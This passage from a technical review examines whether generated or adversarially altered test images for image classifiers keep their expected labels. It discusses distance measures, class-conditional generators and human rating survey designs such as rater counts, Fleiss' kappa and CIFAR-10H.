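| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| Few pixels changed | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, automatic | 37% |
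| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling can't explain the changes. The individual percentages are rough, though, because the design gives only about five labels per altered image, and the counts for the few-pixel attack (55 changed, 34 unchanged, 18 without agreement) add up to 107 instead of 100.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the images whose label had changed. On the few-pixel images, an ordinary network's answer matched the new label people gave 80% of the time. Networks with defences against pixel attacks matched it between 27% and 58% of the time. Seed-label inheritance counts the ordinary network's correct answers as failures and the defended networks' mistakes as passes.

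For one of the networks, a mathematical proof showed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct output on 87% of the test digits. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, its output matched the original label 96% of the time and the label people gave 63% of the time. On 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the output stays the same, and an unchanged output is wrong when the change to the image alters its label.

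### Later results with smaller limits

A limit of 0.4 is large, about 102 of the 255 steps between black and white, so an obvious response is to lower it. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to resist attacks of that size better than any earlier network. A standard set of attacks still made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, then labelled those 2,629.

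The three colleagues judged that 727 of the images (28%) no longer showed the original class. In 39% of the 727, most of them gave the same wrong answer as the network, so roughly 280 of the network's errors match what people saw. In most of the rest, people couldn't make out the object. The panel was small and also misread about one in ten of the original photographs, so some of the 727 were probably hard to begin with. On the other hand, one confident correct answer was enough to keep an image off the list. Even if the true figure is half as large, a limit of 8 steps doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its seed's label.

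The network that guides the search seems to matter more than the limit on how far the image can change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals within an L2 distance of 30, a range in which random changes don't affect what people see. Changes guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers either. When a network trained to resist attacks guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes were aimed at a chosen class, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. People saw each picture for only 0.2 seconds, but varying the time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

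This fits what DeepJanus found with its strong and weak digit classifiers. The more a classifier relies on the same features as people, the more a search has to alter those features to change the classifier's output. A pixel limit that preserved labels when testing an earlier classifier may therefore not preserve them when testing a better one.

A large distance from the seed is also an unreliable sign that the label has changed. For *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people labelled 50 CIFAR-10 photographs that a generative model had altered to fool a classifier. The L2 distances were much larger than in ordinary pixel attacks, yet the majority chose the original class for 94% of the images.

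### Why no distance settles the question

A better distance than L2 might help, but Tramèr and colleagues give a reason not to expect too much from one. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could label every new image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and using the label of the nearest example. An aligned distance is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier, which the tester doesn't have.

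The argument rules out a general-purpose distance that permits every harmless change and excludes every change of class. It doesn't rule out a safe limit, since a tester can always make ε so small that no label changes. Testers still need some measure, and each common one shows something different.

*Latent distance* is the distance between the generator's codes for the two images. A small value means that the generator represents them similarly. SINVAD minimizes this distance, but people still found its images the most confusing of those they rated. The same step can also have different effects depending on where it enters the generator. When Weißl and colleagues blend a blue car with a white truck, the resulting picture varies with the layers they mix.

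*L2 distance between pixels* is small when the total change in brightness is small, wherever in the image the change occurs. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at a distance of 19, and random noise at the same distance is barely visible. Whenever an object fills only a small part of the picture, replacing it produces only a small distance.

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images, and identical images score 1. Adding a bar to the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, but the score stays high because most patches still match. A harmless shift can lower the score. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), adversarially changed photographs had a mean SSIM of 0.892, and cropping two pixels and resizing the picture lowered the score more than the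 adversarial changes did.

*LPIPS* compares two images by the internal activations of a neural network, and a low value means that the activations are similar. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it correlated closely (r = 0.94) with how easily people could notice an adversarial change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had found that pixel norms, SSIM and simpler distances between network activations did not match people's judgements of when a change becomes noticeable, so LPIPS is a real improvement. But people can notice a change that leaves the label intact, such as a digit moving sideways, just as they can easily notice the new bar on the 4. LPIPS helps with the label only when it is so low that people see no difference. In the 2026 comparison, the adversarial changes averaged 0.067 and the harmless crop 0.074, so moderate values don't separate the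 two.

### LATTE and semantic drift

The newest of these substitutes measures distance in a large network that has learned general visual features. Duan and colleagues use one to evaluate LATTE, their 2026 test generator. It makes each image in one pass:

1. **Encode.** A VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE whose latent codes come from a fixed list, encodes the seed.
2. **Pick an anchor.** LATTE picks a real image from another class, the anchor, and encodes that too.
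3. **Step.** It divides the line from seed to anchor into ten equal parts and moves three parts along by default.
4. **Decode.** It replaces the result with the nearest codes on the list and turns them into an image.

Every step therefore moves the image towards another class. On the line from A to B in the previous section, with the seed at −2 and the anchor at +2, three steps lead to −0.8, where 96% of people still say A. A fourth leads to −0.4, where 83% do. If a less typical seed starts at −1.5, only 86% say A after three steps. On this line, the default is safe for a clear seed, but only by a small margin.

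Duan and colleagues measured how far each altered image had moved from its seed by passing both through DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. "Semantic drift" is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The researchers compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
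|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE's images stay closest to their seeds on all three datasets, though the groups overlap a lot. On MNIST, the standard deviations are just over 0.05. If they measure the spread between images, and that spread is roughly normal, a random LATTE image has less drift than a random SINVAD image about 62% of the time.

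It is harder to say whether 0.112 is small, because Duan and colleagues give no figure for two ordinary 4s, or for a 4 and a 9, to compare it with. If two ordinary 4s typically differ by more than 0.112, the image's overall look has probably changed little. But a 4 and a 9 in the same handwriting might differ by less than that, so the label could still have changed. The closest comparison is their own test of longer steps, where drift halfway to the anchor reached about 0.29 on MNIST and stayed below 0.18 on ImageNet.

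A drift figure from one dataset may not apply to another. Mimicry's drift is lowest on ImageNet, but in the small survey by Weißl and colleagues, people recognised the source class less than half as often on ImageNet as on MNIST. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different setups.

Duan and colleagues also found that, on MNIST, the classifier's scores were more evenly spread for LATTE's images than for those of the other tools. So the classifier was least sure about LATTE's images, even though they had drifted least, and contested digits tend to be among the images a classifier is unsure about.

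They accurately describe drift as a measure of closeness to the seed, but they report no human labels for the images. Both the number of failures and the drift rose with longer steps. They read this as a trade-off between finding faults and staying close to the seed, and chose three steps because the gain in failures levels off at about that point. The same curve would appear if many of the extra failures were images whose class had changed. Asking people to label about a hundred failures at each step length would show how many are real faults and how many are images whose class had changed.

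## Does a class-conditional generator guarantee the label?

Instead of staying close to a labelled image, a tester can ask the generator for a particular class. A class-conditional generator g takes a latent vector z and a requested class y, and the tester treats y as the expected label. In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues write the assumption behind this as

O(g(z, y)) = y.

Training pushes a class-conditional generator towards the requested class only on average, over typical latent vectors, and a search for failures tends to end at unusual ones. A tester therefore can't rely on the generator for an endless supply of correctly labelled images, or assume that the right label stays the same however far the search moves z.

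### How a generator learns to produce the requested class

In a conditional GAN, the generator and the discriminator both receive the label. The discriminator can reject a flawless 9 labelled 4, because real 9s don't have that label, so the generator has to produce images that match their labels. Dunn and colleagues use BigGAN, a large conditional GAN for ImageNet photographs.

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use a GAN with an extra network, the auxiliary classifier, which learns to name the class of an image. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

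−d(g(z, y)) − log c(y | g(z, y)),

where d(x) is the discriminator's score for how real image x looks, and c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence that x shows y. No person judges the class at any point. If the auxiliary classifier mistakes some odd 9s for 4s, this loss doesn't penalise the generator for drawing them when the request is a 4.

In a conditional VAE, the encoder and the decoder both receive the label. The latent vector therefore doesn't have to encode whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, and can mostly encode features such as slant and thickness. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) stack two conditional VAEs in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*. The outer one learns to compress images, and the inner one learns the distribution of the resulting latent vectors, so that randomly sampled vectors fall closer to those of real images. Both are trained to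 reconstruct real examples under their real labels. The loss does not directly test what the decoder produces from a new latent vector and the label 4.

Text-prompted diffusion models follow the request through guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

estimate = without prompt + w · (with prompt − without prompt).

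The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model simply uses the prompted estimate, and larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes. High values therefore tie the image closely to the prompt but reduce variety and sometimes quality, as Maryam and colleagues explain. Their benchmark set w to 3.5 when it made seeds and to 1.4 when it mutated them. They justify this as favouring variety in the seeds and adherence to the label during mutation, but by their own description of the scale it does the reverse. The prompt had least influence while the search was pushing the image towards another class. (They chose the values after preliminary experiments, so the setting may still have worked better than the alternatives.)

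A class-conditional generator can miss the requested class before any search begins. On MNIST, the benchmark's classifier assigned a class other than the one requested to 13 of 100 seeds from the diffusion model and 1 of 100 from the conditional GAN. The classifier is 99.46% accurate and should misclassify only about one in 200 ordinary digits, so most of the 13 were probably not ordinary digits of the requested class. Maryam and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model, which was originally trained on colour images, adapted badly to grey ones. Their program discards seeds whose predicted class doesn't match the request.

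### Song and colleagues' check with human raters

Song and colleagues search for a latent vector z whose image x = g(z, y) makes the sum of three terms small:

- −log f(t | x), which falls as the classifier under test, f, becomes more confident in a chosen wrong class t.
- A penalty on every number in z that moves more than a small distance from its random starting value.
- −log c(y | x), which falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the requested class y.

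The hope was that the auxiliary classifier would make different mistakes from the classifier under test and so keep the image in its class. Its term had a weight of 100 for house numbers and faces but 0 for MNIST, so only the generator's training and the penalty on z protected the labels of handwritten digits.

In the main MNIST experiment, the program made 1,000 misclassified images for each requested digit and each of two classifiers, both provably resistant to small pixel changes. Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, or pressed "N/A" if it showed no digit, and the majority answer was used. The majority matched the official label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits, but matched the requested digit for 86.6% of the images generated for one classifier and 88.8% for the other.

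The digit 1 did much worse than those averages. When the program asked for a 1, the majority saw a 1 in 48.3% of the images for one classifier and 57.3% for the other. Requests for a 1 account for nearly two fifths of all the lost labels, and without them the averages would be about 91% and 92%. Perhaps a 1 is so simple that one extra stroke makes it something else. A tester who relied on the overall figure would greatly overestimate how often a requested 1 looks like a 1.

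Song and colleagues also generated images meant to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The majority of annotators still saw the class requested from the generator in 85% of the handwritten digits, 84% of the house numbers and 91% of the faces (where the classes were female and male). So the auxiliary-classifier term made no obvious difference, although the three tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

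An image needed only three votes out of five to pass, and the workers were unanimous on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. Still, the classifier under test does seem to have misclassified the images that passed. Song and colleagues gave the approved digits from the targeted experiment to five other classifiers, which agreed with the requested label on 77% to 95% of them.

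Their paper also gives a theoretical reason to attribute the error to the classifier when its output differs from the requested label. For a linear map with random, independent weights, they bound how much a small change to every input can move the average output. The bound grows with the number of inputs, so by this measure a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores, is more sensitive than a generator, which turns a few numbers into many pixels. They admit that the assumptions are strong. Trained networks don't have independent random weights, and how far the average pixel moves is a poor guide to whether the class changes. In the drawing from the previous section, changing 12 of the 784 pixels turned a 4 into a 9.

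### Where the 80% figure comes from

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, ran the experiment behind the 80% figure in the previous section. It went as follows:

1. **Generate.** BigGAN makes a picture of a requested class. The program discards the picture if the classifier under test doesn't agree with the request.
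2. **Alter.** The program picks a wrong class at random and adds numbers to the activations inside the generator until the classifier outputs that class. It starts with a tight limit on the total size of the additions and loosens it a little at every step.
3. **Judge the original.** Five people say whether the unaltered picture shows the requested class, shows something else, is unclear, or shows nothing meaningful. The picture stays in the experiment if a majority see the requested class.
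4. **Judge the result.** The people who accepted the original then judge the altered picture in the same way.

In a typical run, the judges rejected about 53 of about 192 unaltered pictures (28%), although the classifier had assigned the requested class to every one. Some of the rejections may have happened because the judges didn't know obscure ImageNet classes well, but the form did offer a web image search. The 2021 paper cites these experiments as verifying that the generator consistently produces the requested class, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% rejection rate.

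The 80% applies only to pictures that passed this screening. If 139 of 192 originals show the requested class, and 80% of those still show it after the changes, about 111 pictures (58%) show it both before and after. A tester who uses BigGAN without human screening should expect a rate closer to 58%.

Even that may be too high for the tests in the 2021 paper. The 2020 paper's figure of over 80% is for changes spread across all the generator's layers, whereas the 2021 tests change only the first six. The program needed changes with an average size of 97 to fool EfficientNet, a classifier both papers test, when it could change only the first six layers, compared with 36 when it could change every layer. The 2021 tests also require the classifier to be confident in the wrong class, which means changing the picture even more.

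Dunn and colleagues describe 80% as "certainly high enough to reveal faults", and it is if the question is whether the classifier has any faults at all. If each reported failure independently has an 80% chance of being genuine, the chance that all of ten reported failures are spurious is about one in ten million. At 58%, the chance is about one in 6,000.

Their main experiment in 2021 needed no more than this. They deliberately trained faults into classifiers, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy, and generated 200 tests for each of eight faults. Then they looked for the telltale change in the pictures. Depending on the fault and the direction of the change, it showed up in 9% to 94% of the tests. A person can notice a pattern like that even if a good number of the labels are wrong. (The researchers knew what to look for, though. Counting the same changes for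 a classifier without the fault would show how many of them the generator produces anyway.)

If only 80% of generated images keep their expected label, that is too low for counting faults or repairing a classifier. If one classifier gets 100 reported failures and another gets 85, and about a fifth of all reports are spurious, the whole difference could come from lost labels. A developer who retrains on 200 reported failures under their expected labels adds 40 wrong labels to the training set if 80% are correct, and 84 if 58% are.

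### When the generator errs more often than the classifier

Suppose a tester draws 100,000 images at random from a very good conditional generator. Only 1% do not show the requested class, and the classifier errs on 0.5% of the rest.

| What the image shows | Images | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| The requested class | 99,000 | 495 |
| Something else | 1,000 | About 1,000 |

As with the random changes in the previous section, nearly all the bad images are reported as failures, so about two thirds of the reports (1,000 of 1,495) are generator errors.

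In general, if the generator gets a share r of its requests wrong and the classifier errs on a share s of the good images, the spurious share of the reports is

r / (r + (1 − r)·s).

When the generator and the classifier have equal, small error rates, about half of the reports are spurious. With this classifier, the generator could get only about one request in 1,800 wrong if 90% of the reports are to be genuine. If the classifier's error rate falls to 0.1%, the generator's mistakes cause 91% of the reports.

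A generator could make fewer errors than the classifier, because it can stick to clear, typical examples while the classifier must handle any input it is given. But the two often learn from the same labelled images, so a tester can't assume that the generator learned them better.

### When a search does worse than random sampling

Byun and colleagues compared random sampling with a search, using the same generator and the same classifier for both. Their program picks a label at random, picks a latent vector u of 32 numbers, decodes the two into an image, and keeps the image if the classifier disagrees with the label. In one version, u is a random draw from a normal distribution. In the other, a particle swarm (a group of candidate vectors that move around the latent space and share what they find) looks for vectors with a high value of

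w₁ · uncertainty(u) + w₂ · Σ exp(−uᵢ²).

The program measures uncertainty by running the classifier repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and seeing how much its answers vary. The sum is supposed to keep u among plausible values. Each version ran until it had reported 1,000 failures, and people then judged whether each image was realistic and matched its label.

| Dataset and method | Images generated | Accepted, out of 1,000 | Accepted failures per 1,000 generated images | Rejected failures per 1,000 generated images |
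|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 663 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 310 | 93 | 208 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 687 | 57 | 26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 542 | 150 | 127 |

(The program throws away near-duplicates, so the true rates are somewhat higher.)

In the random MNIST run, only about one generated image in 900 was a spurious failure, but a third of the reported failures were spurious because the classifier's genuine errors were almost as rare.

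On MNIST, the search raised the rate of genuine failures about 42-fold and the rate of spurious ones about 185-fold. The search favors images on which the classifier is uncertain. These can be clear digits that are hard for the classifier, but they can also be images that no longer show the requested class, or any class. If the generator's mistakes cluster in low-density regions of the latent space, which random sampling rarely reaches, a search that enters those regions will find many of them.

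The plausibility term may have been too weak to stop this. It adds up one value for each of the 32 numbers in u, so a single extreme number lowers the total by at most 1 out of 32. Under a normal distribution, 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than 0, so multiplying the values instead of adding them would have penalized an extreme number far more.

Random sampling was also faster on MNIST, taking 5 minutes 42 seconds, while the search took 17 minutes 50 seconds because measuring uncertainty is slow. Byun and colleagues put the human check at 1.7 seconds per image. Including that check, finding each genuine failure took about 3 seconds with random sampling and about 9 with the search. They conclude that random sampling was the better method with this score, and leave open whether a different score would do better. When random sampling needs several million images to find a handful of errors,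 a search may still be worth its extra false alarms.

### Keeping more labels, and the cost

A conditional generator has an advantage over an unconditional one, because changing z should alter the style of a 4 without changing its class. A tester can try to make the output match the requested class more reliably by restricting z to the values seen in training and raising the guidance scale.

Each of these helps only partly. Maryam and colleagues cap every latent number at the extremes observed during training, but this still allows vectors much longer than random ones. If a GAN draws 100 latent numbers from a standard normal distribution, a thousand random vectors will include values slightly beyond ±4. A cap at ±4 therefore allows a vector with every number at 4, whose length is 40, while random vectors nearly all have a length of about 10. Limiting the length as well would rule out such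 vectors. Song and colleagues penalised any number that moved more than 0.1 from its starting value and still lost about half of the 1s. With the larger step on CIFAR-10, people saw the requested class in only 5 of the 22 valid images from the benchmark's conditional GAN.

Firmer control also makes the images more ordinary. Byun and colleagues' classifier got 0.85% of the real MNIST validation digits wrong, but its prediction differed from the label on only 0.33% of the randomly generated ones, so the generator seems to have produced easier digits than people write. (Fashion-MNIST showed no such gap, at 7.3% for real images and 8.2% for generated ones.) High guidance would probably make the digits easier still, producing textbook 4s that any decent classifier can read. The tester would then lose some of the strange but clear 4s that expose genuine errors, along with the badly labelled images.

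Guaranteeing the label is a bigger drawback for boundary testing, because the tester wants images that fall between classes. A generator that always produced a 4 when asked for one would never produce an image halfway between a 4 and a 9. A tester could ask for a blend of the two classes, but then there would be no single expected label to compare with the classifier's output.

### How HyNeA and Detect fix the expected label

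HyNeA, the 2026 generator by Weissl and colleagues, combines a class request with a penalty for changing the picture. For ImageNet, a diffusion model draws a picture of a requested class from random noise, and the program checks that the classifier agrees with the request. HyNeA then attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model to the original, which stays frozen. Connecting layers that start at zero ensure that the copy has no effect at first. The program tunes the copy for this one picture, minimising

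pixel distance from the original picture + cross-entropy to a chosen wrong class,

and stops when the classifier changes its answer. On ImageNet this took only about 17 to 25 runs of the classifier on average.

The label therefore depends on the class originally requested, the classifier's agreement with it, and a small pixel distance. In the BigGAN experiment, people rejected 28% of the images whose label the classifier had agreed with. The pixel distance is the L2 distance from the previous section, so it can be small even when the class has changed. Raters did recognize the class in 79% of HyNeA's images, far more than for the two tools it was compared with. For faces, HyNeA doesn't request a label. It counts a misclassification when the classifier's prediction for an attribute, such as glasses, changes between the original image and the altered one, so a wrong first prediction would go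 unnoticed.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a program that changes one feature at a time and checks whether that feature should matter. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN whose generator contains numbers called style channels, each of which often controls a single visible feature. Detect finds the channels that most affect the classifier's score, changes each one separately, and passes the results to a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. This model classifies the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the task is to spot glasses, for example, the glasses are relevant and the eyebrows are not.

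The expected result depends on this decision. If the feature is irrelevant, the label should stay the same, and Detect reports a failure when the classifier's raw score shifts by more than a threshold, even if the predicted class doesn't change. If the feature is relevant, the label may well change, so Detect adjusts the channel until the image reaches the decision boundary, and the vision-language model then labels the image again. Unlike the other generators in this section, Detect does not assume that a boundary image still has its old label.

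Chen and colleagues define a feature as irrelevant only if changing it never alters the correct label of any image. This condition is as demanding as the similarity constraint in the previous section, and a model can't establish it from some examples. The channels also aren't perfectly separate. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for them, compared with 0.54 for another of StyleGAN's latent spaces. They count a channel as relevant when it clearly changes the glasses and also slightly changes the eyebrows. But a channel that mainly changes the eyebrows and also fades the frames of the glasses could pass as irrelevant, and Detect would then treat the classifier's lower confidence that glasses are present as a fault.

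For the boundary images, the vision-language model replaces the generator as the oracle, and the same arithmetic applies. If the vision-language model mislabels these images more often than the classifier does, most disagreements between the two will be the vision-language model's mistakes.

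## How do human raters assign labels, and how do surveys treat ambiguous images?

An image can lose its intended label even if it stays close to the seed or the generator was asked for a specific class, so researchers show images to people to check whether reported failures are genuine. The most common survey asks two people about each image and doesn't let them answer that they can't decide. An ambiguous image can therefore be counted as a genuine failure, a label-changed image or even an invalid one, but never as ambiguous.

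### The usual survey

Riccio and Tonella used this design in their study of invalid inputs, and Maryam and colleagues followed it closely in their benchmark. Both groups recruited people through Mechanical Turk and accepted only workers who had had more than 95% of their earlier work approved by clients. For each image, the worker picked a class from a list or chose an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". Each survey contained one attention check, an image with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. Two people completed each survey. Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people for 1,080 images, and Maryam and colleagues needed 364 people for their study.

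These safeguards are fairly weak. An approval rate covers past tasks of any kind, so it provides little evidence of how carefully someone looks at digits. If the attention check offers the same 11 answers as the other digit questions, a person who clicks at random passes it one time in 11. Because the same two people rate every image in a survey, one careless worker affects about ten images.

In both studies, two raters who name different digits still make an image valid, and only valid images count towards label preservation. For the ambiguous image in the first section's table, where the expected label is 9 and the votes split 50% for 9, 45% for 4 and 5% for no digit, two randomly chosen raters give these answers:

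| The two answers | Chance | What the survey records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 25% | Valid, label preserved |
| 4 and 4 | 20% | Valid, label not preserved |
| 9 and 4 | 45% | Valid, but the rule for the label is unclear |
| A digit and "not a digit" | 9.5% | A disagreement about validity |
| "Not a digit" twice | 0.25% | Invalid |

The image has a 90% chance of counting as valid. The most likely outcome is one vote for each digit, and neither group says how it recorded the label in that case.

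Each of the 14 label-preservation percentages reported by Riccio and Tonella matches a whole number of images divided by the number that both raters called valid. For example, one figure is 9% with 46 valid images, which matches 4 out of 46. This suggests that they kept images in the total even when the raters chose different classes. Maryam and colleagues report the counts and also divide by all valid images. It is unclear whether one vote for the expected label was enough for an image to count as label-preserving, though the natural reading is that both raters had to choose it. Both groups put their experimental data online, which would resolve this if it includes the raters' individual answers.

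If both votes were necessary for an image to count as preserving its label, the images that did not count include both label-changed and ambiguous ones. A label preservation rate of 60% would then not mean that the other 40% of the images clearly show something else.

The two studies also treat disagreements about validity differently. Riccio and Tonella dropped images whose validity the raters disagreed about before calculating the share that was valid. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded them too, but their percentages are out of all reported failures, so a disputed image lowers validity as much as one that both raters rejected. In the first study, raters agreed that 67 of SINVAD's 100 house-number images were valid and 7 were invalid, and disagreed about the other 26. Validity is therefore about 90% if the disputed images are excluded and 67% if they stay in the total.

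### What two votes can show

Suppose that a share p of people would call an image a 9 and the rest would call it a 4. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two raters agree 50% of the time on an image that splits people evenly, so half of the most ambiguous images appear unambiguous. With a 70/30 split, they agree 58% of the time. Five raters are unanimous much less often, only 6% of the time for an evenly split image and 17% for a 70/30 image.

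Two matching votes are also weak evidence about any one image. Even if only 22% of people see a 9, two raters will both say 9 about one time in 20. If "clearly" means that at least 95% of people agree, a researcher needs 59 unanimous votes to be 95% confident that an image meets that standard.

The rule for coding disagreements between raters matters too. Suppose 100 reported failures have an expected label of 9, of which 40 are clear 9s, 20 are clear 4s and 40 split people evenly. On average, two raters will both say 9 for 50 images, both say 4 for 30, and disagree on 20.

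| How the researcher treats the 20 splits | Label preservation |
|---|---|
| Counts them as not preserved | 50% |
| Leaves them out | 62.5% |
| Counts them as preserved, because one rater saw a 9 | 70% |

Even the strictest rule overstates the number of genuine failures, because it counts the 40 images that clearly show a 9 plus ten ambiguous ones that both raters happened to label 9.

We also can't tell from the number of splits how many images are ambiguous. We would expect the same 20 splits if each of the 100 images divided people 89 to 11, and then no image would reach the 95% threshold. With five raters per image, we could tell these two situations apart, because the raters would divide 3 to 2 on about 25 images in the first and about 10 in the second.

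Using two raters per image makes sense if a researcher only wants to know what share of all votes goes to the expected label, because 2,000 votes give a more precise answer when spread over 1,000 images than when concentrated on 100. Two raters are therefore a sensible choice for comparing the averages of several test generators, but a poor one for deciding which images to report as bugs or add to the training data.

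### Short answer lists for ImageNet

ImageNet's 1,000 classes, unlike the ten digits, are too many to list easily on a survey form. Riccio and Tonella started all their ImageNet searches from images of pizza and gave raters four options: the expected class, the classifier's predicted class, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often for that task, and the same two general options.

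A list like this can steer people's answers. Someone who would call a brown disc an omelette if asked openly may settle for "pizza" if it is on the form. In the first study, "pizza" was also a possible answer to every ImageNet question, so an attentive worker could guess what the pictures were supposed to show. Both effects push answers towards the expected label and make failures look more genuine than they are. Naming the predicted class has the opposite effect, because a rater who hadn't thought of a pie may see one after reading the word. Neither study tested different lists on the same images, so the size and direction of the overall effect are unknown. The longer list should steer people less towards any one class, but it still contains only the expected class and classes that the classifier often predicts.

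The general options also lose information. A clear image of a bagel is valid because bagels are an ImageNet class, while a clear image of an omelette is invalid because omelettes aren't. Unless "bagel" is listed, a careful rater using either form would choose "Another real-world object" for both. The CIFAR-10 form has no correct answer for a clear picture of a chair, because its only alternative to the ten classes is "Not a real-world object".

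Researchers could avoid most of this by asking people to name the object in their own words before showing them a list. Someone would then have to match the answers to classes, but that is manageable for a few hundred images.

### "Unsure" answers and Fleiss' kappa

Raters in the HyNeA survey could answer "Unsure", but they did so for only 2.5% of HyNeA's images and 7.5% of the images from each of the two comparison tools. Weissl and colleagues received 11 usable responses for one batch of images and 9 for the other.

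These low figures don't show that people agreed. Like SINVAD's confusion score, an "Unsure" option records only the doubt people notice in themselves, so it misses images on which people confidently disagree. To find those images, researchers have to compare different people's answers.

Fleiss' kappa does this by measuring how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. Suppose n people rate each image, and nᵢⱼ of them give image i the answer j. The share of pairs of raters who agree about image i is

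Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Let P be the average of Pᵢ over all images, and let pⱼ be the share of all answers that are j. If people answered at random in those proportions, two of them would agree with probability Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ². Kappa is then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

It is 1 if everyone agrees about every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Here is an example with four images and five raters:

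| Image | Votes for 9 | Votes for 4 | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |

Overall, 28 of the 40 pairs agree, so P = 0.7. Half of the 20 answers are 9 and half are 4, so Pₑ = 0.5 and κ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

In the survey by Weissl and colleagues, kappa was 0.336, which they describe as fair agreement. So raters disagreed a good deal, even though they seldom chose "Unsure".

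Kappa is easy to misread, though. With four different images, three that all five raters call a 9 and one that they split 3 to 2 in favour of 9, agreement rises from 70% to 85%, but kappa falls to 0.17. This happens because 90% of the answers are now 9, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. A generator that nearly always keeps the label can therefore get a lower kappa than one that makes many ambiguous digits. Kappa also gives one number for a whole set of images, so a tester needs the votes on each image to identify the ambiguous ones.

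### Fifty votes per image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) showed in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that collecting many votes per image is feasible. To train classifiers on the full spread of human answers instead of a single label, they collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, or about 51 per photograph. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

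Each participant sorted 200 photographs by clicking one of ten class names around the picture. The program shuffled the names between participants so that a habit of clicking in one place would not consistently favour the same class. An obvious photograph appeared after every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 of 2,571 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. Someone clicking at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting the required eight out of ten right, so this filter is far stricter than a single question.

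With 51 votes, the margin of error for an evenly split image is about 14 percentage points either way. This estimate is rough, but easily good enough to distinguish a 50/50 image from one that 95% of people label the same way. With ten votes, the margin is about 31 points.

CIFAR-10H is only a partial model for surveys of generated images. Its raters had no "none of these" option, which is reasonable for real photographs from ten known classes but not for the output of a search. Peterson and colleagues also asked people to answer as quickly and accurately as possible. Some of the minority votes are probably misclicks or hasty guesses, so a few of them don't make an image ambiguous.

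Cost is not a good reason to stop at two votes. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 answers, which took about 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 votes on each of 100 reported failures would cost $37.50 before platform fees, though the pay is only $6 an hour and researchers should probably offer more. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 23 images, with two questions about each. At their rate per image, the same 5,000 votes would cost about $435.

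A researcher can also start with five votes per image and collect another 45 only for the images on which those five people disagree. In the example with 40 evenly split images and 60 clear ones, this takes about 2,200 votes instead of 5,000 and misses two or three of the ambiguous images. Starting with two votes per image would miss about 20.

### Small pictures and unfamiliar classes

People can also disagree because an image's resolution is low, which is partly why Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 × 32 pixels. When photographs are sharp and show clearly different objects, people make so few errors that a small number of answers reveals little.

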